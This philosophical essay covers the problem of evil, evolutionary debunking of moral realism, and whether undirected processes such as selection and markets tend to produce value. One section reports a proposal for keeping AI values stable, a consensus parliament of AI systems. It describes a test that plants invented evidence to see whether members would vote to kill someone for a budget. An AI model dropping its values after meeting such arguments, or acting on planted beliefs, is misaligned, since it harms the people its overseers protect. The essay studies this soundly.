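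Useless pain is also what one would expect if nature is indifferent to people. A person trapped in a fire gains nothing from the pain of burning, and neither does a child in the last weeks of cancer. Pain evolved because it gives useful warnings, and there is no reason to expect evolution to have made it stop when a warning can no longer help. A good God who gave people pain as a warning would have had a reason to make it stop then.

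Peter van Inwagen replied in 1991 that nobody can say how likely this pattern would be under theism. For all anyone knows, every possible world with higher animals either contains suffering as bad as this world's or is massively irregular, with miracles constantly interrupting the laws of nature. Such irregularity might be as serious a defect as the suffering. Draper answers that God might have unknown reasons for allowing the pain, but might equally have unknown reasons for preventing it. Without a reason to think the first more likely, the two possibilities cancel out, and the known badness of pain still counts. Van Inwagen could refuse to assign any probabilities here, even equal ones, but then he would also have to give up saying that the world looks like the work of a good God.

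### Purpose without a personal God

Draper's hypothesis concerns persons, so it could be true of a universe with an impersonal tendency towards value. Thomas Nagel, an atheist, argues for such a tendency in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012). He thinks consciousness and reason can't be reduced to physics and are too remarkable to be accidents, so a satisfying explanation would show that they were fairly likely from the start. Theism tries to provide one from outside the natural order. Nagel instead suggests that nature has teleological laws, which make some outcomes more probable because of where they lead. He presents this as speculation and says that for now he can only argue that the problem exists.

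Grey (1987), in *Evolution and the Meaning of Life*, had already objected to ideas of this kind. He argues that natural selection and genetics explain why human beings exist, as they explain why starfish do, and that there is no reason to expect a further explanation for one species. Nagel can reply that he is asking about all conscious life, including spiders. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, who reviewed Nagel's book, made the more damaging objection that a remarkable event need not have been likely. Any particular person's birth depended on a long chain of chance meetings between her ancestors. Each meeting has an ordinary explanation, and nobody concludes that the laws of nature were biased in her favour. Unless Nagel can show why minds are different, their improbability gives him no reason to add new laws.

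In *Why?* (2023), Philip Goff argues that the fine-tuning of the physical constants is much more probable if the universe is in some way directed towards value. But he thinks the amount of suffering counts against an all-powerful good God, so he considers alternatives, including teleological laws, a designer with limited powers, and a conscious universe with its own aims.

The usual objection is that there may be a great many universes with different constants, some of which would allow life by chance. Goff calls this reasoning a fallacy. If a visitor walks into a casino and sees someone roll a double six, she can't infer that the casino is full of other players, because their rolls would make no difference to this one. His critics answer that nobody could have observed a universe without life, so the visitor should be someone the doorman lets in only when somebody rolls a double six. Philosophers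 still disagree about which comparison is right. But even if Goff is right, fine-tuning alone would establish very little value correspondence, as Kahane points out.

### Kahane's dilemma

People who find this bleak may wish that the universe had served value properly. Kahane argues that they could be wishing for only two things. One is the "upside-down moral order", in which every horror still happens but is justified. He points out that when people ask what would have happened without the Holocaust, they imagine that Hitler never came to power, not that Holocaust deniers were right.

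In the alternative world, where the horrors never happen, nobody who has ever lived would exist, so the child with cancer would be spared only by never having been born. Human beings came from millions of years of predation and early death, and a good God would have had no reason to make people that way, or to choose this species at all. Even a small improvement would have changed who was born. If a storm had prevented a single Neolithic massacre, different people would have met and had children, and almost everyone alive since would have been someone else.

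Kahane accepts that this world would be far better than ours, but argues that it wouldn't be better *for* anyone who has lived, except those whose lives were not worth living. Even for them, he says, it makes more sense to wish for something closer to actual history, such as an earlier end to slavery. How much this matters depends on how much weight one gives to improvements that benefit no existing person. Someone who thinks about all the animals that have starved since life began may consider the loss of her own existence small by comparison.

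A weak purpose would escape the dilemma, since it could have led to human beings without justifying what happened along the way. Kahane considers one example, Mill's underpowered God, and finds that the world people know would be just as indifferent if such a God existed. The dilemma also applies only to wishes about how the world has been. Kahane notes that people could make the world fit their values better from now on without erasing anyone, though he considers this "almost as fantastic" as divine intervention.

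## How did an indifferent process produce people with ideals, and does that discredit them?

Natural selection has produced people who object to the suffering it involves. That is surprising, because caring about others sometimes reduces a creature's own chances of surviving and reproducing. Biologists have found several ways in which the benefits of caring can make up for this loss. They explain some ideals much better than others.

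### How helping spreads

A gene that makes an animal give up food or safety for others ought to disappear, because its bearers leave fewer offspring. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when it will spread instead. Relatives are likely to carry the same gene, so help for a relative can produce more copies of the gene than it costs. According to Hamilton's rule, help spreads when

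rB > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and r is how closely the two are related, which is roughly the chance that both inherited the same copy of a gene from a common ancestor. This chance is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for first cousins.

Suppose that an animal that helps another has 1 fewer offspring, and the recipient has 3 more. A gene for helping full siblings gains 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for each 1 it loses, so it spreads. A gene for helping first cousins gains only 0.125 × 3 = 0.375 and dies out. A cousin would have to gain more than 8 offspring for the gene to spread, and for a stranger, whose r is about 0, no benefit would be large enough. Animals don't need to know any of this. A reed warbler feeds whatever chick is gaping in its nest. The chick is usually its own, so the habit helps it pass on its genes, though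 it also lets cuckoos use reed warblers as foster parents.

Help can also spread between unrelated animals. The American biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that animals benefit from helping those likely to return the favour. With the same cost and benefit, the chance of getting an equal favour back has to be more than 1 in 3. Since helpers do badly if they keep helping cheats, Trivers thought that selection had also favoured gratitude, guilt and indignation. The favour can also come from someone else, because people who hear that someone is generous may be more willing to help her. In a model that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1998, this kind of cooperation can last if the chance of knowing another person's reputation is more than C/B, which is again 1 in 3.

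None of this easily explains why people who will never meet die in the same army, but cultural group selection might. If a group's norms make its members share food in bad years and fight together, the group may conquer its neighbours, outgrow them or attract imitators, and so spread its norms. This works only if groups stay different from one another. Intermarriage shrinks the genetic differences between neighbouring groups, but cultural differences can last because newcomers tend to adopt local norms and locals punish those who don't. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records of how often groups in New Guinea had died out to estimate that a single beneficial norm would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread. That is too slow to explain moral changes that took a few generations.

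Together these mechanisms explain much of ordinary morality. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, by the philosopher Sharon Street (2006), lists judgements that people make across many times and cultures. They think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that one good turn deserves another, that altruists deserve praise, and that people who harm them on purpose deserve to be shunned or punished. Street then reverses each judgement. It is logically possible to think that kindness is a reason to hurt whoever showed it, but hardly anyone does. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull towards protecting their young and helping those who have groomed them.

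Street thinks that selection influenced moral judgements indirectly, by shaping simpler tendencies that people share with other animals. She calls the details of this story speculative. Whether someone believes she ought to repay favours probably depends more on her upbringing than on her genes. But different evolved tendencies would have led to different moralities. Darwin made the same point in *The Descent of Man* (1871), writing that if people had grown up under the conditions of hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

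### Concern for strangers and animals

All these mechanisms favour partiality. With the costs and benefits above, kin selection doesn't favour helping even a cousin, and norms that help a group win wars needn't include mercy for the losers. Yet some people give a kidney to a stranger, pay anonymously for malaria nets, or stop eating chickens even though chickens can't repay them. Universal kindness is therefore the ideal that most needs further explanation.

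Concern for people outside the family may be a by-product of a disposition that evolved to help relatives. Justin Horn, in *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism*, suggests, while admitting that this is speculation, that most small children our ancestors met may have been close relatives. A disposition to be gentle with all small children would then have been highly adaptive, and it now benefits unrelated children too. He compares this to the taste for fat and sugar, which helped people survive when food was scarce but now contributes to heart disease. The account explains why someone would rescue a neighbour's toddler better than it explains why someone who feels nothing for a distant child would still conclude that the child matters just as much.

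In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer argues that people reached their ideals by reasoning. People who live together have to justify their actions to one another, and "because it is good for me" persuades nobody else. Once they start giving reasons that others could accept, they may notice that the same reasons apply to outsiders, and then to animals. This explains how people can come to care about creatures they feel no affection for. It doesn't explain as well why anyone acts on the conclusion, since many people follow the argument but don't give money to help.

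A third explanation is that institutions taught people to treat strangers well. In 2010, Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported on games in which people from 15 populations divided money with an anonymous partner. People made more equal offers where they bought more of their food in markets and, on some measures, where they belonged to a world religion. Both trade and large religions bring people into regular contact with strangers. But the partners in these games came from the same community, so the results show fairness that doesn't depend on friendship, which is much narrower than concern for animals such as chickens.

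The explanations are compatible. Feelings that evolved for relatives may supply the motive, while arguments and institutions direct it towards non-relatives. Whether the ideal's origin counts against it depends partly on how much each contributes.

### Street's dilemma

Suppose someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that she believes it only because somebody gave her a pill designed to make her do so. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts this case from the philosopher Richard Joyce. After the discovery, she no longer has any reason to hold the belief, though it could still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild in Australia. Debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to beliefs produced by natural selection.

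Street aims her version at realists about value, whom she defines as people who think some things are good or bad independently of everyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after careful reflection. She asks how natural selection, which has deeply influenced human values, relates to these independent truths.

Suppose first that selection's influence on our values is unrelated to the moral truths. Relying on those values would then be like sailing for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. So many sets of values are logically possible that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had pushed people towards the true one. A realist who accepts this should conclude that most of her moral beliefs are probably wrong, perhaps even her belief that it is bad for children to get cancer.

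She may object that people can correct their values, since they have reflected on them for thousands of years and rejected many. Street agrees, but points out that people can test a moral judgement only against other moral judgements. If selection has distorted them all, reflection means sorting "contaminated materials with contaminated tools" and does not help to correct them.

The alternative is that selection did track the truth. Derek Parfit suggested that it may have given human beings the ability to respond to reasons, much as it gave giraffes long necks. Street thinks this is a poor scientific hypothesis. An animal that notices a fire or a lion is more likely to survive, because fires and lions kill animals. Nothing similar explains why noticing that it ought to feed its young would help an animal. Animals that feed their young leave more surviving offspring whether or not they ought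 to feed them, so the moral truth adds nothing to the explanation. Horn adds that even if parents had a duty to kill their children, the belief that they should care for them would have been just as useful.

The tracking hypothesis also has trouble explaining moral beliefs that many people now reject. People readily treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. This tendency is hard to explain if selection favoured moral beliefs for being true, unless outsiders really do matter less. It is easy to explain if selection favoured whatever helped people reproduce, since members of the group were more likely to be relatives or to return a favour. Some philosophers still defend tracking, including Artiga (2015), who argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections fail. But any defence has to explain why selection would have given people true moral beliefs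 about their own children but false ones about other people's.

A realist could also say that moral knowledge is a by-product. No one's ancestors had more children because they understood astrophysics, yet people can do astrophysics with abilities that evolved for other purposes. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue along these lines that evolution discredits egoism but not universal benevolence, because people arrive at universal benevolence by reason. Street replies to by-product proposals in general that an ability to grasp moral truths would have to be highly specialised, and is no more likely than an eye to have appeared by accident. This reply is less convincing against an account that relies only on ordinary reasoning, but reasoning needs premises. Someone may reason that if her own pain matters, so does a stranger's, but evolution would have led her to believe that her own pain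 matters whether or not it does.

Horn also doubts that people can identify the beliefs that selection hasn't influenced by looking for ones that don't help anyone reproduce. Gentleness towards strangers' children may not help, but selection could still have produced it. Nobody has settled whether universal benevolence is a similar by-product of selection, which would make it as suspect as partiality, or came from reasoning, which might make it less suspect.

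The badness of pain looks like the realist's best case because it seems so obvious to whoever is in pain. Street asks what realists mean by pain. If they mean a sensation, regardless of how the person feels about it, then it is hard to see what reason she would have to stop it if a drug made her enjoy it. If they mean a sensation that she is averse to, then its badness depends on her attitude. Many realists would accept the second definition without thinking they had conceded much. They can say that a person's aversion is part of being in pain, and that her pain is bad whatever she or anyone else believes about it.

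### Enoch's reply

Street thinks that a realist who sees any connection between selection and moral truth must say that selection tracked the truth. David Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, offers the realist another option. Two things can be correlated without either causing the other, as ice cream sales and drownings are because hot weather increases both. His argument runs roughly as follows.

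1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection favoured beliefs that helped people to survive and reproduce.
3. So it tended to favour beliefs that count survival, and what promotes it, as good.
4. So those beliefs tend to be true, even though selection did not favour them for being true.

The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains that Enoch needs only a weak form of the first premise, in which survival might be good merely because it makes other good things possible. He also thinks there is less to explain than it may seem, because people are often wrong about morality, and may have started with a few roughly correct beliefs and improved them by reasoning. Enoch describes the explanation as a kind of pre-established harmony. Selection favours survival regardless of value, but survival overlaps with something valuable. Similarly, a river concentrates gold because it is dense,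 and gold is also expensive.

That overlap may itself seem too lucky. Enoch answers that selection could hardly have favoured anything except survival and reproduction. His account also replaces many coincidences, one for each true moral belief, with a single one. He thinks human ability in mathematics depends on similar luck.

Horn's more serious objection is that the realist isn't entitled to the first premise. Selection would have made people believe that survival is good whether or not it is, so this is one of the beliefs in doubt. The woman who took the pill can't reassure herself by reasoning that it made her believe baobabs are native to Australia, that they are native there, and that the pill must therefore produce true beliefs. People who judge history by values that history gave them face a similar problem.

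Realists can reply that this standard is too strict. Nobody can show that her senses are reliable without using them, and few people conclude that they should stop trusting their eyes. Dogramaci (2022) argues that, as far as philosophers can tell, evolution is as likely to explain why people are reliable about morality as why they are reliable about what they see. But an explanation of eyesight has to mention real things that people see, such as lions, whereas an explanation of moral beliefs, if Street is right, never has to mention real values. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that the dilemma raises no new problem for realists, because they can accept one horn if a certain claim about value is true and the other if it is false. That may be so, but realists would still want to know whether the claim is true, since that determines which horn they can accept.

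Even if Enoch's premise is true, it supports some ideals more than others. It supports beliefs that helped people survive, such as the belief that parents should feed their children. But contempt for outsiders may also have helped people survive. To arrive at universal kindness, people have to reason beyond what selection favoured, and the premise doesn't guarantee that they will reason correctly.

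### What anti-realists gain and give up

Street concludes that people should give up realism. She illustrates the alternative with a constructivist view, on which what someone has reason to do depends on which of their value judgements would survive if they tested them all against one another. This view leaves no coincidence to explain, because selection helped to supply the attitudes people start with, and the truth about value depends on those attitudes. People can still be mistaken. For example, a man who judges that outsiders matter less is wrong if that judgement would not survive being tested against everything else he values.

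The drawback is that the truth about value then depends on the values people started with. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, and the mothers soon mate with them. If human beings had evolved more like lions, they might have approved of killing stepchildren even after long reflection. A constructivist can condemn this by the standards of people as they are, but she can't say that the lion-like people would have been missing some further fact. In a later paper, Street likewise accepted that an imaginary Caligula who wants above all to torture others, and whose values are perfectly coherent, has reason to torture them.

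Anti-realism may also give less protection from debunking than it seems to. Dale and Saad point out that constructivists take their own theory of the nature of morality to be true whatever anyone thinks of it, and evolution might have distorted the thinking that led them to it. Particular moral beliefs are at risk too. If someone thinks that wasting food is always wrong, but would give this up on learning how humans came to think so, then by the constructivist's own standard she is already mistaken.

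Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) holds that people know many moral truths that do not depend on their minds. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that even if this is right, knowing what one in fact ought to do doesn't settle what to do. If so, less depends on whether moral realism is true than philosophers on either side tend to assume. A woman who wants to found a children's hospital may come to doubt that there is an objective fact that children should not suffer, and may learn that her tenderness towards them began with kin selection. If she cared about the children themselves, she still has the same reason to build the hospital. She has lost that reason only if what mattered to her was obeying a moral order independent of people.

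### Building uncertain values into lasting systems

Debunking has larger practical consequences for people who want to make their values last. Dale and Saad write about how to give powerful AI systems the right values, though parts of their argument would also apply to a constitution. If human values are hopelessly mistaken, there is nothing worth building in. Telling the system to follow whatever moral theory is true wouldn't help, since choosing that instruction already requires a value judgement. They consider debunking arguments against all human values the least plausible kind. Narrower arguments against retribution, or against favouring human beings over other animals, might persuade a founder to leave out only some of her values.

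A system that can reason may come across these arguments itself, and if it does so only after training, its values may change unexpectedly. Its makers could try to keep the arguments from it, but a capable system would probably find them and might infer from the secrecy that they were good. They could also train it to accept only the sound arguments, but it might learn the wrong lesson. If it gave up favouritism towards human beings because that came from tribal instincts, it might also give up special care for friends and family.

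Dale and Saad think it is better to err on the side of changing too little. A safe system could become dangerous by accepting a bad debunking argument, whereas accepting a good one would not by itmake a dangerous system safe. They compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead of her, who can recover from most mistakes but not from one that destroys her future. They tentatively propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only with a high level of agreement. To test it, researchers might invent evidence that people think premature death is bad only because of how they evolved. The members would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. If the rules required consensus, a single vote against would block the killing.

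This caution is only as good as the values that the members start with. A parliament of eighteenth-century slave owners who had to agree unanimously would have protected the slave trade from every argument against it. Dale and Saad also want overseers to be able to correct the system and update its members, which would help if the overseers had better values than the members. They admit that the design suits decisions that can safely wait, so it would work badly for urgent ones, such as those a driver makes on a motorway.

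Longtermists, who think improving the far future is among the most important things people can do, have recently disagreed about whether debunking threatens their optimism. Many of them want to prevent human extinction partly because they expect the future to be good on balance. They can't calculate this, so they have to rely on judgement, which a critic may suspect selection has biased. Other things being equal, people who felt hopeful about humanity's future would have had more children than people who thought it would be better if humanity died out.

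Defenders of optimism reply that such stories are too easy to invent. Pessimism could have been useful too, because pessimists notice dangers. To show that selection favoured a belief, one would need evidence that the tendency to hold it is heritable and that it affected how many children people had in ancestral conditions. Few people in those conditions can have had any view about the far future. Selection could have made people reproduce just by making them want sex and care for their babies. Many people also feel that there is no moral reason to create extra happy people, which would be surprising if selection had favoured enthusiasm for a large future population.

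The critic could instead make the weaker claim that selection favoured hopefulness in general, and that this affects how people judge the far future. This is more plausible, but it also needs evidence. Even if true, it would only undercut the optimists' confidence, as the pill undercuts the belief about baobabs, and would not give anyone a reason to expect a bad future.

### Holding an ideal and realising it

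Someone who is satisfied that her ideals are sound may take comfort in where they came from. If selection produced creatures who want justice, perhaps it tends to produce justice too.

The same inference fails for simpler desires. Selection gave animals hunger, which is useful because food is often scarce. It also gave people a fear of death, yet they still grow old and die. A desire can spread because it makes its owner act in useful ways, even if the world seldom satisfies it. The desire for justice may be similar. Indignation is useful because it deters cheats, so it would do nothing for anyone's reproductive success in a world where everyone was already fair. An ideal may even be a sign that the world in which it arose fell short of it.

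Under Hamilton's rule, for example, selection in the population described earlier spreads kindness towards siblings and eliminates equally self-sacrificing kindness towards cousins. Someone born there might think about what she feels for her brother and conclude that everyone deserves as much. Selection would then have produced a person with the ideal of universal kindness while working against much of the kindness that the ideal requires.

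A species can also do very well by the standard of natural selection without getting any closer to its members' ideals. Human beings, for example, could fill the planet with descendants who all believed in universal kindness but seldom practised it. *Evolutionary Success* (2023) describes an imaginary species that keeps expanding by squandering resources and destroying its competitors, and suggests that many people would be uneasy about calling it successful. In *On the Darwinian View of Progress*, published in the London Review of Books, the economist Amartya Sen distinguishes the quality of a species from the quality of its members' lives. Reproductive success, the ability to outnumber and outlive competitors, doesn't measure the quality of those lives, even if it can look like a neutral measure of the quality of the species.

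Ideals can still change the world through the people who hold them, as hunger did. For most of human history, hungry people ate what they could find. Some began to farm only in the last 12,000 years or so, and even then people starved when the harvest failed or a ruler took the grain.

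## When does a process bring about a good it does not aim at?

Natural selection was not aiming at flight, and only a tiny fraction of possible genomes build a working wing, yet flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, philosophers at the research organisation Forethought, use this example in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) to argue that even if very few possible futures come close to the best one, it does not follow that humanity has almost no chance of reaching one of them.

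Moorhouse and MacAskill add that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if a society hit a narrow target that nobody was aiming at, unless something explained it. Flight evolved without being aimed at because animals that could glide or flap a little better escaped more predators or found more food, and so left more offspring. The essay's other example is a ship's crew who want their wages but don't care about reaching a certain island. The ship still gets there if they are paid only for doing their jobs and those jobs together amount to sailing to the island. In both cases what the process rewards correlates with the target, and the result lasts only as long as the correlation does. Many birds have lost the ability to fly on islands without ground predators, where flying uses energy and brings little benefit.

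It is easy to pick such examples in hindsight. Natural selection has acted on so many variants over so many generations that it was bound to produce something remarkable, and we don't count the remarkable things it never produced. Flight evolved at least four times, which is better evidence that natural selection tends to produce it than a single origin would be.

### How strong the correlation has to be

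A small model shows how much correlation a process needs. The numbers are illustrative arithmetic and don't describe any real process. Imagine 1,000 options, which might be firms, laws or ways of behaving. Each has a score on the selection criterion and also a value, which the process ignores. Measure both in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that they are jointly normal, meaning roughly that each follows a bell curve and that value tends to rise in a straight line with the score. The process keeps the option with the highest score, which for 1,000 options is about 3.24 on average. If r is the correlation between score and value, then

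expected value of the winner = 3.24 × r

At r = 0.5, the winner is on average 1.62 standard deviations better than a typical option. Choosing directly by value would raise that average to 3.24.

The winner may do better or worse than this average, and the spread around it is √(1 − r²). An option is in the top 1% for value if it is more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average. So the chance that a winner with a score of exactly 3.24 is in the top 1% is

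P = 1 − Φ((2.33 − 3.24r) / √(1 − r²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. At r = 0.5, the winner's value is spread around 1.62 with a standard deviation of 0.87, so it has to beat its own average by 0.82 of those standard deviations. It does so about 21% of the time.

| Correlation r | Expected value of the winner | Chance of the top 1% | Chance of the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
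| 0 | 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 21% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 91% | 34% |

A process that takes no account of value can therefore do far better than chance. Even a middling correlation with value raises its chance of landing in the top 1% of outcomes from 1% to about 20%. Ideals differ in how narrow a range of outcomes they accept, and if only the top 0.1% will do, the process usually fails even with a correlation of 0.9.

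### Why correlations fail at extremes

The model assumes that the correlation is as reliable for the winner as for everything else, and it often isn't. Among people who don't get enough to eat, those who eat more tend to be healthier, but someone who always chose the largest meal on offer would end up ill. Suppose that value depends on the score s in a similar way:

value = s − 0.3s²

Among options with ordinary scores, a higher score nearly always means a better option, and the correlation across all 1,000 is about 0.92. But value peaks at a score of about 1.67 and then falls. A winner with a score of 3.24 has a value of only 0.09, which is worse than about 46% of the options. The straight-line model, using the measured correlation, would have predicted a value almost 3 standard deviations above average.

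Moral views that agree about ordinary improvements can disagree about more extreme ones in the same way. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider hedonism, on which a good life is one full of pleasure, and the view that a good life is one in which people get what they want. On both views, better health improves the lives of almost everyone alive today. But as technology lets people pursue either goal further, the best lives on the two views become less alike. A life designed for maximum pleasure might end up as undifferentiated bliss in which the person hardly wants anything.

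Selection can also destroy the correlation that made it useful. Showy flowers usually contain nectar, so bees do well to visit them. But because bees do this, an orchid can attract them without making any nectar, and many orchid species do. While these orchids are rare, they barely affect the correlation, but they can spread because they don't spend resources on nectar. Economists call a similar problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once governments rely on them for control.

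### Markets

Markets are the best-known example of such a process. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that people get their dinner from the butcher's regard for his own interest, not from his benevolence. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that hardly anyone has tried to make the whole world rich, yet humanity is vastly richer than a few centuries ago. Smith described people who bring about such unintended benefits as led by an invisible hand, and the philosopher Robert Nozick later used the term *invisible-hand explanation* for any account of how something that looks planned came about without a plan.

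Such an explanation needs a mechanism, which in markets is mostly price. Suppose a town has a dozen bakers and one butcher. Bread is cheap and meat is expensive, so some of the bakers' children can earn more as butchers. As they open shops, the price of meat falls. The town gets a reasonable mix of trades although nobody worked out what mix it needed.

An experiment with self-replicating computer programs suggests that competition depends heavily on adjusting prices to produce a division of labour. In *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) divided the programs into 400 groups and let a program copy itself faster if it performed one of five logical tasks. Some tasks had larger rewards than others, but each reward was fixed, so a program gained nothing extra by taking up a task that the rest of its group neglected.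 When programs competed only within their own group, the average group ended up performing fewer than one of the five tasks. When the researchers also copied whichever groups performed the widest variety of tasks, the average rose to about 4.5.

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu each proved a general version of what economists now call the first welfare theorem. Suppose prices have settled so that supply equals demand and everyone buys what she likes best among the things she can afford. Then the outcome is *Pareto efficient*, which means that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off.

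The proof is short if people only trade goods that they already own. Suppose there were some other way to share out the same goods that was better for Ann and no worse for anyone else. At the market prices, Ann's new bundle must cost more than she could afford, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as they could afford, or they could have bought that bundle and had money left for something more. Adding up over all n people gives

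p·x₁ + … + p·xₙ > p·e₁ + … + p·eₙ

where p is the list of prices, eᵢ is what person i owned at the start, and xᵢ is what she would have under the new plan. But the two sides price the same goods at the same prices, so they have to be equal. There can be no such plan.

The theorem holds only under demanding conditions. No buyer or seller can be big enough to influence prices. Everything people care about must have a price, which rules out a factory that poisons a river without paying for the damage. People must always want a little more of something, and they must know what they are buying. Smith didn't trust traders to satisfy the first condition, and complained that people in the same trade seldom meet without conspiring to raise prices.

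Even under ideal conditions, efficiency is a weak ideal. If two people have ten loaves between them and one of them owns all ten, the outcome is efficient, because the other can gain only if the owner loses. Amartya Sen wrote in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that a society can be Pareto optimal and still be "perfectly disgusting". He later argued that people can starve where food is plentiful. By his estimate, Bengal had about 13% more food in 1943, when a famine killed some three million people, than in 1941, when there was no famine. Many of those who died were labourers and fishermen whose earnings no longer bought enough rice. The second welfare theorem shows that, under somewhat stronger conditions, a market can reach any efficient outcome if people start with the right shares. But somebody has to decide which shares are right, and doing so means aiming at justice.

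Markets select for profit, which correlates with meeting the needs of people who can pay. A child with a common cancer in a rich country benefits because many companies want to make money from treating her. Eflornithine cures a form of sleeping sickness, but most of the patients were poor people in rural Africa, and its manufacturer stopped making it in the mid-1990s. Production resumed in 2001, after aid organisations had campaigned for it and another company had begun selling the same substance in a cream for unwanted facial hair. The cream was a lucky coincidence for the patients, like the ones that protect the child in Kahane's Russian roulette example.

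Animals can't pay for anything. A farmer who crowds hens into smaller cages can sell cheaper eggs and win customers, so profit may correlate with the hens' suffering. That suffering isn't a loss under the first welfare theorem, because hens are not among the people whose gains and losses it covers.

### Wade's flour beetles

Some mid-twentieth-century biologists, including Vero Wynne-Edwards, believed that natural selection had made animals limit their own breeding for the good of the group. Predators that held back would not exhaust their prey, so their populations would survive while greedier ones starved. This would be the kind of group selection that may have spread human norms, but acting on genes. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), a popular essay, explains the flaw in this idea. Foxes that breed freely eat the rabbits that restrained foxes leave. In one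 simulation that Yudkowsky cites, restraint lowers an animal's fitness by only 3%, and groups of restrained animals do twice as well as selfish groups. Even then, restraint disappears in groups of 50, though it survives in groups of 25.

In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), the American biologist Michael Wade made group selection among flour beetles much stronger than it usually is in the wild. He kept 48 populations in each treatment, started each one with 16 adults, and counted the adults after 37 days. In one treatment he founded the next 48 populations with beetles from the largest populations, and in another with beetles from the smallest populations. In a control treatment every population founded one successor, so selection could act only on individuals within populations.

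The populations responded within three or four generations. Goldsby and colleagues report that after nine rounds, the populations Wade had selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20. The controls also shrank, from over 200 adults to about 50, which Wade attributed to selection among individuals. Cannibalism is one likely cause. Flour beetles eat one another's eggs, which feeds the eater and reduces its competition but shrinks the population. Competition among these beetles left fewer of them alive, unlike competition among butchers for customers, which tends to leave a town better fed.

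Wade's result is famous mainly for what happened in the small populations. Yudkowsky writes that the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than to breed less and live in peace with enough food for all. Wade's own claim is more modest. He tested the beetles afterwards and found changes in fecundity, development time, body weight and cannibalism, which he said were together responsible "in part" for the differences in population size. His summary of the results does not mention a preference for female larvae. Goldsby and colleagues confirm that cannibalism was higher in the lines selected for small populations and lower in those selected for large ones. So cannibalism did help to keep the small populations small, but changes in how many eggs the beetles laid may have helped too.

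Work on a related species suggests that cannibalism can have a large effect. Shostak (2014), in *Sublethal Exposure to Diatomaceous Earth Increases Net Fecundity of Flour Beetles*, mixed a powder of fossil algae into the beetles' flour, in doses too low to kill them. The beetles laid 20 to 30% fewer eggs, but they ate so many fewer eggs that the number left each day rose to as much as 2.1 times the normal level.

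A population can be small because few beetles are born or because many get eaten, and Wade's criterion didn't distinguish between the two. Had he wanted peaceful beetles and used low numbers as a sign of restraint, he would have got small populations that weren't peaceful. Selecting for large populations happened to reduce cannibalism, although he wasn't selecting for gentleness.

Wade's result is typical of such experiments. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, lists a dozen laboratory studies of group selection, and in every one the groups responded, usually more than the classic models predict. Part of his explanation is that selecting whole groups also selects for how their members affect one another. He tested this with communities of two beetle species. Lines he had selected in opposite directions differed clearly while the two species lived together, but the differences vanished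 when he separated the species.

Animals can affect one another for better or worse, so the results of breeding depend heavily on which groups the breeder keeps. In a 1996 study, the geneticist William Muir wanted hens that could live together in large cages. Selecting the individual hens that laid the most eggs might have favoured bullies, so he housed each family in a shared cage and kept or rejected it as a whole. Annual deaths fell from 68% in the second generation to about 9% in the third. Muir was aiming at the hens' wellbeing, and he succeeded because he chose a criterion that correlated with it, whereas a process without an aim has no breeder to make that choice.

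### Self-interest

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether any correlation could lead humanity to a mostly-great future, which they define as one at least half as valuable as the best feasible future. They first consider self-interest, imagining that nobody tries to do what is best overall but most people pursue their own interests and learn what is really good for them. Self-interest has already made humanity rich, so perhaps it could make the future good in other ways. They agree people would probably get much more of what they want with advanced technology, but they think such a world could be vastly better than today's and still only a fraction as good as it could have been.

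Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two assumptions under which self-interest might be enough to bring about a highly valuable world. The first is that the value of a world is the total wellbeing in it. The second is that goodness is a property of experiences that people can notice directly, so that having a good experience tends to make them believe it is good. If both are true, people looking for the best life for themselves might all come to want the same highly valuable experiences. Moorhouse and MacAskill think these views have some merit but that nobody should be confident in either. Even if both are true, the best experiences might be possible only for minds very unlike ours. A bat, for example, can't learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. If people could have the best experiences only by ceasing to be themselves, self-interest would give them no reason to bring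 such experiences about.

If either assumption is false, the process can fail to bring about the good in more ways. Someone who cares only about herself has no reason to create extra happy people unless she benefits from them, and she might create digital servants with bad lives if they were useful to her. Natural beauty may be valuable without being good for anybody. Some egalitarians think a gain for someone already rich can make the world worse by increasing inequality. People may also fail to pursue their own good. If pleasure is all that matters in a life, the best life might be that of a machine for producing pleasant experiences, and many people would refuse to become one.

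The arguments about natural beauty and inequality will persuade only people who accept the theories of value behind them. The point about servants rests on a much weaker assumption, that some of those whose lives are at stake have no bargaining power. This is already true of hens and of people who haven't been born yet. A market could meet every condition of the first welfare theorem and still serve them badly.

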